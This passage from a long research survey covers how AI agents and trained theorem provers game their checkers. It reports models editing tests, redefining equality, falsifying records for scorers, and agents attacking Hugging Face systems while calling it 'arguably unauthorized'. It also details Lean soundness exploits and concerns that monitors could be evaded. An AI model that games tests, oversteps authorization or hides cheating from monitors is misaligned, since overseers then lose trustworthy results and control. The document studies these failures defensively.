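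|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Edit the tests | over 14% | over 79% |
| Flawed test | Recognise the test, or change the answer from call to call | over 28% | under 21% |
| Interpreter fault | Redefine how values compare | over 14% | under 21% |

In the right-hand column, flawed tests and interpreter faults together make up less than 21%. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these tasks, so it passed at least roughly 7% of them by redefining a comparison. In one case, the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrapped it in an object that counted as equal to any text. In another, o3 wrote a comparison whose result changed after the test had sorted the objects once.

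The conflicting tasks probably inflate the share of interpreter faults. No ordinary number equals both 4 and 5, so an agent that leaves the tests alone has to do something odd to pass. In the one-off version, an agent needs only a line that returns 5 for the input 2, and OpenAI's models mostly wrote such lines.

Other sources give less evidence on frequency. OpenAI says that the vast majority of the cheating in its training runs consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, so most of it exploits flawed tasks. METR published no breakdown by kind in 2025 or 2026. Its examples include both tampering and interpreter faults, and the graphics program combined the two by reading the scorer's memory and disabling the clock. GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions that revealed hidden tests also look like cases of interpreter faults.

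The clearest interpreter faults occurred in the Hugging Face incident, where an uploaded file made a server reveal private data. The flaws were in production software written by outside companies and were unrelated to how the agents were scored.

Interpreter faults therefore seem to be a minority of reward hacks, because agents usually have an easier option. An operator who removes the easier options can't count on interpreter faults staying rare. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had relied on editing them, but special-casing and redefined comparisons still worked.

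### Whether the agents knew

These agents receive a description of the task in plain words, unlike an evolved robot or AlphaEvolve on the triangle problem. After o3 planned its cheat on the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating matched what the user wanted.

METR tested whether instructions could stop o3 from cheating by adding different ones to a single task and running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that would have real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived, and that models may treat such tests as games in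 which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

Zhong and colleagues had more success with instructions, but theirs told the agent what to do when a test was wrong, and o3 still cheated on a third of the puzzles. OpenAI similarly lists the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of the July incident. An agent may be more likely to respect a limit if it has another acceptable way to finish.

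During the Hugging Face attack, some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably out of bounds. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Another held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because the task did not cover those systems, until a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agents seldom tried to mislead people, however. Greenblatt and OpenAI both found that the falsified records were aimed almost entirely at the automated scorer.

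Other evidence is harder to interpret. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models often wrote no reasoning about their cheating and did not reliably report it when asked. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. A model that gives no sign of knowing it took a shortcut may not have recognised it as one, or may have known without writing it down. In one ImpossibleBench run, Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching a wrong test as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. The justification was good enough that Claude Opus 4, which they had set to look for cheating, did not flag it.

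Models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the agents worked in large projects. Developers could train agents against such monitors, but METR warned in 2025 that this might teach them to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as AutoCAT's agent learned to do with its detector. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of cheating, because they might have learned to evade detection.

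## Theorem provers trained against a proof checker

Coding agents rarely need an interpreter fault because they usually have easier ways to cheat, but a theorem prover has fewer options. It writes a proof in a formal language, a program checks the proof, and training rewards the prover when the program accepts. Nobody asks the prover to look for faults in the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar arrangement for safe AI, with a small proof checker as the gatekeeper, so trained provers are the closest thing to a direct test of whether generators find and use such faults.

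*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known theorem prover from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The prover writes proofs in Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* (a system for writing and checking formal proofs). In each round of reinforcement learning, it wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used the training method that Mroueh analysed. By Mroueh's formulas, the only accepted proof in a group of 32 gets a push of about 5.6, compared with 1.7 in a group of four. A rare trick that works on a hard theorem therefore gets a strong push the first time it succeeds.

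### The layers of Lean

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof, often as a series of *tactics*, commands that each do part of the work. This one proves that the order of addition doesn't matter:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

`Nat.add_comm` is a fact from Lean's library, and the tactic `exact` offers it as the whole answer.

Lean's *front end* reads the text, runs the tactics and assembles a *proof term*, an expression in Lean's basic logical language. The *kernel* then checks the term, and if it is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its *environment*, the record of everything accepted so far. A mistake in a tactic should not endanger the result, because the kernel should reject any invalid term the tactic produces. In *The State of Lean* (2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, calls the kernel small and trusted, and lists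 a parser, a tactic framework and a compiler among the many parts outside it.

The trusted base for an ordinary proof is therefore the kernel and the software it runs on. A reader also has to trust the theorem's statement, because a correct proof may prove the wrong thing. The reader must trust any *axioms* too, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics needs only three standard axioms. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap, which Lean treats as an extra axiom and normally flags with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem uses.

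The Lean compiler turns Lean programs into fast machine code. Tactics run as programs, but a finished proof term doesn't depend on how they ran, so the compiler is outside the trusted base unless a proof relies on the result of a compiled computation.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, describes how a Lean file can define new syntax, run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, and even change what the word `theorem` does (*metaprogramming*). A gatekeeper that opens an untrusted Lean file in the ordinary way therefore runs the generator's code before checking anything.

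### Proofs that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek released the prover in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model proved 217 of 244 theorems in the test half of MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and 49 of 658 in PutnamBench, which draws on an undergraduate competition. Within days, Lean users who read the published proofs had found at least three that proved nothing. Jason Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarised the problem for the DeepSeek team. It arose in five steps:

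1. The model wrote a proof that used the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a fact that fits the current goal. When the search cannot finish the step, `apply?` leaves a `sorry` in the gap.
2. The same proof contained a jump in type level. Lean sorts types into numbered levels to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets. The 7-billion model often made the jump with `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set, which may be infinite, into an ordinary number.
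3. In Lean 4.9.0, this combination made the front end lose the theorem. Lean gave no warning about the `sorry` and did not add the theorem to the environment.
4. The kernel therefore never received a proof term to check.
5. DeepSeek's checking program apparently looked only at Lean's messages. It saw no error and counted the theorem as proved.

This is an interpreter fault by the test of the intended machine, because a front end working as designed would have reported the `sorry`. Newer versions of Lean already reported it when Rute wrote. DeepSeek had kept the old version to match the testing environment of its previous prover, which made results comparable but also preserved the bug.

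Rute went through the standard checks and found that some of them would also have missed it.

| Check | Would it have caught these proofs? |
|---|---|
| Compile all the proofs as one Lean project | No, because Lean reported no error |
| `#print axioms` on each theorem | Yes, but only by complaining that the theorem did not exist |
| lean4checker, which runs the kernel again on the recorded theorems | Not alone, because Lean had recorded no theorem |
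| An autograder that compares the submission with a reference file | Yes, by Rute's account |

The gatekeeper failed because its designers took the absence of an error message to mean that the kernel had accepted the proof. The kernel itself worked correctly.

Ren and colleagues report, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the unexpected finding that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger one had not, which raised their total from 49 to 62. They observe that it often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which the larger model did not, and suggest that the technique helped with problems about the sizes of finite sets. They don't mention a fault when discussing it. At least two of the 7-billion-parameter model's Putnam proofs were among the three bad ones, and Rute considered the other uses of the pattern especially suspicious. George Tsoukalas,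 who leads PutnamBench, had received DeepSeek's proofs by 5 May and was still checking them.

The scores also show where the trick helped. When it wrote proofs without reasoning first, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11 Putnam problems with 32 tries at each and 23 with 1,024. When it reasoned first, the same increase in tries took it only from 9 to 11. At least 2 of the 23 proofs (9%) are known to be bad, compared with 1 of the 217 (about 0.5%) on the easier MiniF2F. The selection formula predicts a difference in this direction, but the counts are tiny and nobody had yet checked all the proofs.

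The model used this fault unprompted, and the researchers had neither planted nor noticed it. It is less certain how much of this behaviour training caused. Ren and colleagues attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning, and a rewarded trick should become more common, but they published no record of how often it appeared during training. There is also no evidence that the model represented `apply?` as a cheat. People routinely use that tactic honestly, and Rute pointed out that the trick may have looked like a legitimate step in the model's own reasoning, which outsiders had not seen.

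### Traps or a smaller target

The case started an argument among Lean users about what to fix. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), the pseudonymous developer of the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, argued that because provers earn their reward directly from the checker, enough exploration will find any flaw in it and training will reinforce the flaw's use. Repairing one flaw after another would then lead to a permanent arms race. GasStationManager proposed adding *canaries*, statements known to be false, to the training set. Any accepted proof of a canary shows that the checker is faulty. An operator could also include a statement and its negation and watch for a model that proves both.

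Rute disputed the premise. He expected a well-designed checker to expose only a small amount of heavily inspected code. Other kernels could check the same proofs, developers could occasionally translate proofs into another logic, and somebody could eventually verify the kernel itself. In his view, DeepSeek had trusted the front end too much, and the existing tools lacked a standard way to confirm that the theorem proved was the one originally stated. With such a tool, only "some sort of ingenious exploit", such as a true kernel bug, would remain. He also doubted that canaries would work well on language models, which may not attempt an obviously false statement.

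Suppose that 3 of the 256 theorems in each round of training are false and serve as canaries, that the model makes 32 tries at each theorem, and that one try in 10,000 uses a fault that would prove anything. The 96 tries at the canaries have about a 1% chance of exposing the fault in a given round, and a 62% chance over 100 rounds. In those 100 rounds, the model would also earn about 81 undeserved rewards on the other theorems. If those rewards made the model use the fault a hundred times as often, the canaries would have a 62% chance of exposing it in each round. Canaries are therefore late but dependable at catching a fault that training makes the model use more often, provided that the model treats false statements like any others. They miss a fault that works only on particular true theorems.

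GasStationManager warned that if developers discard each model that proves a canary and keep training the others, they may end up with models that avoid canaries but still exploit the fault elsewhere. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved this way when he deleted the mutants that ran too fast in his test. Repairing the checker when a model proves a canary avoids this selection effect, but the model keeps whatever habit it has already learned.

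Rute's plan also has a weak point. Because thorough checks are slow, he would allow a fast checker inside the training loop and reserve the rigorous one for periodic tests and published results. This would keep bad proofs out of the results, but the model would still train against the weaker checker. GasStationManager had earlier urged laboratories to use the safest available checker in training despite the slowdown. GasStationManager agreed that Rute's tool was very necessary, and Rute called the remaining worries fair.

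### Two models read the proofs

GasStationManager also suggested having a language model read each proof without access to Lean. In an informal trial, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 judged the bad MiniF2F proof step by step. The proof was supposed to show that if *n* non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least *n*. Both models rejected it and pointed to the `apply?` line. Another participant, Thomas Zhu, found that o3 had also reported several nonexistent errors and that Claude had missed some real ones.

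Both models then rejected a correct proof that exactly 11 whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Lean's kernel had accepted the proof after a lot of computation. The models understood the mathematics but could not follow a chain of compressed tactics.

Both readers did better when GasStationManager asked only whether each intermediate statement was true. They then approved the outlines of both proofs, including the bad one. But one of the errors Zhu had identified makes the bad proof's central step false. The step was supposed to be the inequality between the average of *m* numbers and the *m*-th root of their product. The model wrote the root as a power of 1/*m* but used whole-number division, which rounds down. For *m* = 2 the power is 0, and any number to the power 0 is 1, so the step claims that any two non-negative numbers average at least 1, which is false for two zeros.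 The Lean fault had let a false step into the proof of a true theorem, and both readers apparently read the step as the inequality its author must have meant.

Two proofs are far too few to estimate an error rate, and both models are now old. The trial does show a weakness in readers that fill in what a proof ought to say, a tolerance that formal checkers are designed to remove.

### Trusting the compiler

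Some proofs require a calculation that would take Lean's kernel too long. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with all the hand-written code it may use in place of Lean's own definitions.

GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on the MiniF2F solutions published for Kimina-Prover, a rival of DeepSeek's prover, and found that 11 used `native_decide` and the rest passed. With o3's help, GasStationManager examined one of the 11 and concluded that it only counted the elements of a small set. That use was harmless, and nothing suggests that the Kimina models had found a fault in the compiler. However, their habit of using `native_decide` would have led them to such a fault if it had helped their proofs pass.

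James Hanson posted a short example in another discussion that shows how little it takes to derive a contradiction in Lean. Lean allows a programmer to define a value and attach a different implementation for compiled code. Hanson defined a value as true and told the compiler to use false. The kernel can then prove that the value is true, `native_decide` can prove that it's false, and any statement follows from the contradiction.

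In September 2026, Trail of Bits, the security firm behind the post on weird machines, found a contradiction in Lean that needed no such deliberate mismatch. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a string. If the function is asked for one byte at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results proves that the empty string equals a non-empty one. The company used this contradiction to give a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

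The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test new code-review instructions, so people and a model found this fault while looking for faults. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom the proof depends on. A check that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. The Lean team had a fix ready for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and fixed the remaining disagreement five days later.

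Banning compiled evaluation is a minor restriction in pure mathematics but a more serious one when certifying software, because the software has to run, and a proof about a program's logical definition does not cover a compiled version that behaves differently. GasStationManager made this argument to Rute in 2025, and the string function is an example of the problem.

### Checkers that expect a hostile proof

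SafeVerify compares a submission with a reference file containing the trusted statement, checks the axioms and reruns the kernel. It reads Lean's compiled files, which hold proof terms in the form the kernel uses in memory. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) showed that this can let an invalid proof pass. Hanson used unsafe code to disguise a negative number as a natural number and passed it to the kernel. The kernel's fast arithmetic then concluded that the number was neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. From that contradiction he proved Fermat's Last Theorem using one standard axiom.

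The proof passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify but failed in Comparator, a newer tool from the Lean developers. Comparator runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports its theorems as plain text, and builds fresh proof terms from the text. As intended, this narrow format could not represent the corrupted number, so Comparator read back an ordinary 4,294,967,296 and the proof no longer worked.

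Hanson wrote his exploit by hand, using metaprogramming that no legitimate proof would need. GasStationManager patched SafeVerify within six hours. Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, said the number itself was a distraction. The kernel relies on the rest of Lean to build its input properly, and he expected that attackers could exploit this in many other ways. He called such problems systemic and probably unfixable within ordinary Lean, which he described as a fast path for well-intentioned users.

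Comparator still depends on a kernel being correct, so the remaining defence is to check proofs with several kernels. Slides by the Lean team from June 2026 list the C++ reference kernel and three others: nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Anyone can submit another through a public website. If two kernels disagree on a proof, at least one has a bug, and developers learn of it without having to suspect the proof.

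### Soundness bugs in the kernel

In 2025, Rute considered a kernel bug unlikely. In July and August 2026, people using AI found several. These were *soundness bugs*, which let a checker accept a false statement, and each could produce a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction.

| Fixed in 2026 | What the kernel got wrong | AI involvement | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Allowed an undefined variable inside certain definitions | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
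| 28 July | Skipped the check on an unused part of a type | Ramana Kumar's exploit had AI assistance | Passed Comparator and an old nanoda |
| 21 August | Let the answer to one question depend on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found it with internal models | nanoda caught the exploits |
| 21 August | Mistook a malformed type for an ordinary one | OpenAI's internal models wrote an exploit | nanoda also fooled |

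Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 play down the bug that Hulin found. To exploit it, an attacker needs to run a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to fake a proof.

Kumar's exploit was more serious. On 25 July he published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Kumar, who co-wrote a formally verified proof checker called Candle, knew the disproof was false. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used it playfully to launch his company.

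The bug concerns types defined by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, may consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. When a definition places the new type inside an existing container, such as the list in this example, the kernel replaces the container with a temporary type. If the container has a parameter that none of its contents use, the replacement omits that parameter, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof put a malformed expression in such a parameter. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), a public vulnerability record, describes the expression as one that reads a field of one type from a value of an unrelated type.

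The kernel nanoda did check the vanished parameter, but an older version had a different bug and failed to confirm that the type named in such an expression was the right one. Kumar's proof therefore needed two unrelated bugs, because it relied on an expression that Lean never inspected and nanoda would accept. Lean's developers fixed their bug an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Their post-mortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that nanoda's author had fixed the other bug a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirm that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator, and advise anyone who expects malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

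One of the August bugs is a small weird machine. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its method never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise a true equality. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results in a structure that grouped equal expressions together. Suppose it could not directly establish that A equals C, but could establish that A equals B and that B equals C. The check of A against C would fail if it ran first, but succeed after the other two checks had put all three expressions in one group. A proof's author could therefore change the kernel's later results by choosing which checks ran first. An OpenAI agent used this in two different exploits that made the kernel build inconsistent rules for a type, and proved `False` from those rules. Lean's release notes of 21 August (2026) record that the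 repair stores each result separately.

The same notes describe faults in the software that the kernel relies on. Lean counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow the count, corrupt memory and use the corruption to prove `False`. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for very large numbers, could also return wrong results in rare cases. Independent kernels that avoid Lean's runtime and GMP do not share these faults.

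The exact number of these bugs that AI found is hard to determine because the developers don't credit every fix. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve kernel changes made after the July reports, when the developers were reviewing the code closely. Five of these fixed soundness bugs, two of which affected proofs that had passed Comparator. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post on the Collatz case, points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

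### Whether a trained prover has used one

AI systems have found kernel soundness bugs, and at least one agent has written working exploits for them, so AI systems can do both on request. None of Lean's records up to 21 August describes a prover that met a kernel bug during ordinary training and used it for reward, so DeepSeek's case, which involved a front-end fault, remains the clearest example of unprompted use by a trained prover. However, OpenAI has not explained how its internal models found the bugs that Selsam reported. In the LessWrong post, Max writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all of them or discovered some when a model was cheating in training.

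The two kinds of fault may differ in whether a prover's ordinary code can trigger them. Kumar's bug can be reached only through metaprogramming that passes a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the front end, which would have caught the error. A prover that writes normal tactic proofs would almost never do that by accident. DeepSeek's model needed only `apply?` and a function from the standard mathematics library, both of which are part of what it normally writes. An operator could block the first route by rejecting any submission that contains metaprogramming, but blocking the second requires checking what the kernel finally recorded, as `#print axioms` would have done.

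Max and Thomas have bet $256 on the 2025 dispute. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it need 48 hours or more to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug or a subtly wrong theorem statement. Max expects laboratories to train heavily on Lean because it gives a clean reward, and he expects the resulting models to cheat.

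Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, agrees that more soundness bugs will appear and that some models will cheat, but he expects people to notice quickly. Anything that passes Comparator has to go through the plain-text file, which cannot run code, and experts can then load its contents into a fresh copy of Lean and examine them in many ways. Kumar's definition fails one of the simplest of these tests, since writing it back out as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Thomas is more worried about long proofs. He thinks people can audit a short proof well but might miss a small exploit in an enormous one. AI systems already write enormous proofs, such as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines.

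## Search against small and formally verified interpreters

People using AI found soundness bugs in Lean's C++ kernel, which nobody had proved correct, and most of the other interpreters described so far came with even less assurance. A *formally verified* program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification. Several teams have searched hard for faults in such programs. If they had found as many as in browsers, proof-based checkers would offer little protection. A determined search that finds nothing is evidence against the worry that a strong generator will always get past the checker.

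### Random programs against eleven compilers

A compiler counts as an interpreter here because it gives a source program its effect. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, for which a compiler may do anything. A strange result from a program with undefined behaviour therefore doesn't show that the compiler is wrong. Csmith builds each program piece by piece from a grammar, checks each piece for undefined behaviour, and throws away the pieces that fail. The finished program prints a checksum of its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that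 compiler is presumably wrong. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found in 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger. Of the bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM, 23 appeared even with optimization switched off. In a test of a million random programs, GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for about 54 and LLVM 2.8 for about two, after both teams had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found. All these programs were meant to obey the rules of C, so a gatekeeper that checked only those rules would have accepted them.

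One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler whose main translation steps come with proofs. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which had no proof. In one, the front end got the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` wrong because it treated signed numbers as unsigned. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a certain field. CompCert put −44,432 in that field, but the next tool in the chain rejected the code, so no wrong program resulted.

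CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to part of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the development version and found no case where it generated wrong code. It had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

This null result is meaningful because they had tuned Csmith to test exactly those middle stages. It does not extend to programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or strings, which Csmith could not generate. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, also describes CompCert as "lightly optimizing", so it has fewer places for the kinds of bugs that Csmith is best at finding.

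### A parser that stopped the fuzzers

A parser's job is closer to a gatekeeper's. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) presents EverParse3D, which generates C parsers from a description of a message format. The parsers are proven to accept only messages that fit the description, never read outside the message, and never let their arithmetic overflow. They also read each byte at most once, so a sender that shares memory with the receiver can't change a message between its check and its use. A gatekeeper that reads an output twice is open to this attack if the generator can edit the output between reads.

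Microsoft uses these parsers in the Windows component that carries network traffic between virtual machines and their host. About 5,000 lines of description produced over 22,000 lines of C. According to slides hosted by the IETF, an internet standards body, the verified code now checks every network packet that passes through Microsoft's Hyper-V system.

A separate security team fuzzed the parsers and found no bugs. Sage, a fuzzer that uses a constraint solver to reach new code, also found none in several days of running. Microsoft did not publish the full details of its tests, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were.

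The new parsers also made several older fuzzers useless, because they rejected everything the fuzzers produced and nothing reached the code behind them. The engineers began using the format descriptions to help the fuzzers write only valid messages. Like the improved fuzzers, a generator trained to satisfy a parser learns to write outputs that the parser accepts. A verified parser therefore protects the code behind it much better against random input than against a trained generator. Swamy and colleagues also state that their proofs do not cover the whole network component.

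### Where the faults lay in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three formally verified research systems. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement, while Chapar stores data across servers with a weaker guarantee. They read the code and specifications, ran tests that reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk, and found 16 bugs.

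| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside the first |
| Specification | 2 | The proof still passed after a patch removed a safeguard |
| Verification tools | 3 | The checker could accept incorrect programs |
| Implementation of the distributed protocols | 0 | |

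The hidden command is much like an exploit. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a client's data contained them. A client could ask for a key whose name included a line break followed by another command, and the server would run both. It would then send each later answer to the wrong request.

Another of the 11 bugs arose in code that Verdi's tools had generated from its verified source. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the generated function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not account for memory use.

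The specification bug in IronFleet is more worrying for a gatekeeper, because somebody who relied on the proof alone would not have known about it. IronFleet's servers are supposed to carry out a repeated request only once, and their code did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this feature, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not require the feature.

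Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines that connected proved and unproved code, so a small program is not safe just because it is small. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

In the mailing-list reply *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to comparing these systems with ordinary software that contains protocol bugs. He wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't answer that because it did not compare teams with equal budgets. But it does help an operator choosing an interpreter, who mainly needs to know which faults remain.

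The tools that check proofs have faults too. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C also found undefined behaviour in some programs generated by Csmith, which was designed to avoid it. Fuzzing also exposed bugs in commercial tools that chip designers use to check that a circuit matches its C description. Some were soundness bugs, so the tools could approve circuits that did not match.

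### AI agents against verified code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post by the blogger kirancodes, describes using a Claude agent to test lean-zip, a data-compression library. Ten AI agents had written the library in Lean and proved much of it correct. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up.

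The agent ran 16 parallel fuzzers over about 19 hours, totalling 105.8 million runs. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on past attacks on zlib, the standard C compression library. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, but found two faults elsewhere.

The first bug was in the archive reader, which no theorems covered. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the reader would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

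The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reads as much of the file as it can into a 23-byte space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this too. The cause was a wrapped number, as in Feldt's aircraft simulator and the V8 compiler.

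The null result for the Lean code deserves some caution. AFL needed more runs than that to produce its first valid JPEG, so the search was not exhaustive, although this agent started from 359 example files. The tools also checked for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have detected a wrong answer. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor could have written, so it would still be true if the decompressor returned nonsense for a file that an attacker wrote by hand.

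For comparison, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a search against the ordinary C version of zlib. The model set up the fuzzing, ignored one crash that real programs would almost never trigger, and found several problems that were more serious. The two searches used different models and different rules for what counted as a bug, so the contrast is only suggestive.

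Searchers have also reported bugs in code that proofs cover. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found three in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptographic library. One was a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of a decryption step. A proof that code matches such a specification would not show that the code is correct. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, and had an interest in finding fault. But Cryspen had asked to hear of any bug that verification should have caught, and anyone can compare a constant with the published standard.

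AI agents can now write verified checkers as well as attack them. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built checkers for the answers of untrusted problem-solving programs. The proofs still relied on several compilers, on the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle, and on parsers that no human had read. Independent reviewers found faults that the agents' own tests had missed, in both the specifications and the trusted code. The paper recommends verifying even the step that prints the result, because a checker can reach the right verdict and print the wrong one. Almost all the agents used the same model, so an agent reviewing a specification could overlook the same mistakes as the agent that wrote it.

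Small, security-critical code without a full proof fared worse. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an agent that wrote specifications for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android, and tested the code against them. The agent found four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt protected memory.

### Two versions of one small program

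CompCert and lean-zip show that proofs can remove errors from a program. Dullien asked what happens if something goes wrong anyway, for example because failing hardware changes a bit in memory. His password store, mentioned earlier, accepts a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers, and keeps up to 5,000 pairs. Anyone who submits a stored password receives its secret, and the program then deletes the pair.

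He defines security through a game. The attacker first interacts with the program to prepare it. A defender then stores a random password and secret, and the attacker interacts with the program again. The program is secure if the attacker's chance of obtaining the secret is at most the number of inputs sent divided by 2³², the chance from blind guessing. That chance is about 1 in 4,300 after a million inputs and 23% after a billion, so even a perfect program needs a limit on inputs.

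The attacker can also flip one bit of memory of their choice, once. Dullien wrote two versions of the program. The first keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches the whole array every time. The second is faster because it keeps stored pairs and free space in two *linked lists*, in which each record holds the address of the next. Neither version has a bug if the hardware works. Dullien shows that the attacker can exploit the linked-list version but gains nothing against the array version.

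In a simplified layout, each record takes three cells: a link, a password and a secret. The defender's record is in cells 105 to 107. The next free record starts at cell 108, and the program stores that number to track where the next pair goes. The attacker changes 108 to 104 by flipping one bit. When the attacker then stores a pair with password 11 and secret 22, the program writes the record starting at cell 104 instead of 108.

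| Cell | Before | After the attacker stores the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | Secret from an older record | Link to 105 |
| 105 | Defender's link | 11 |
| 106 | Defender's password | 22 |
| 107 | Defender's secret | Defender's secret |

The attacker now submits 22 as a password. The program looks at the record starting at 104, finds the password 11, and follows the link to 105. That record's password is in cell 106, which holds 22, so the program prints the secret in cell 107. The program has followed only its ordinary steps, and the attacker has not had to guess anything.

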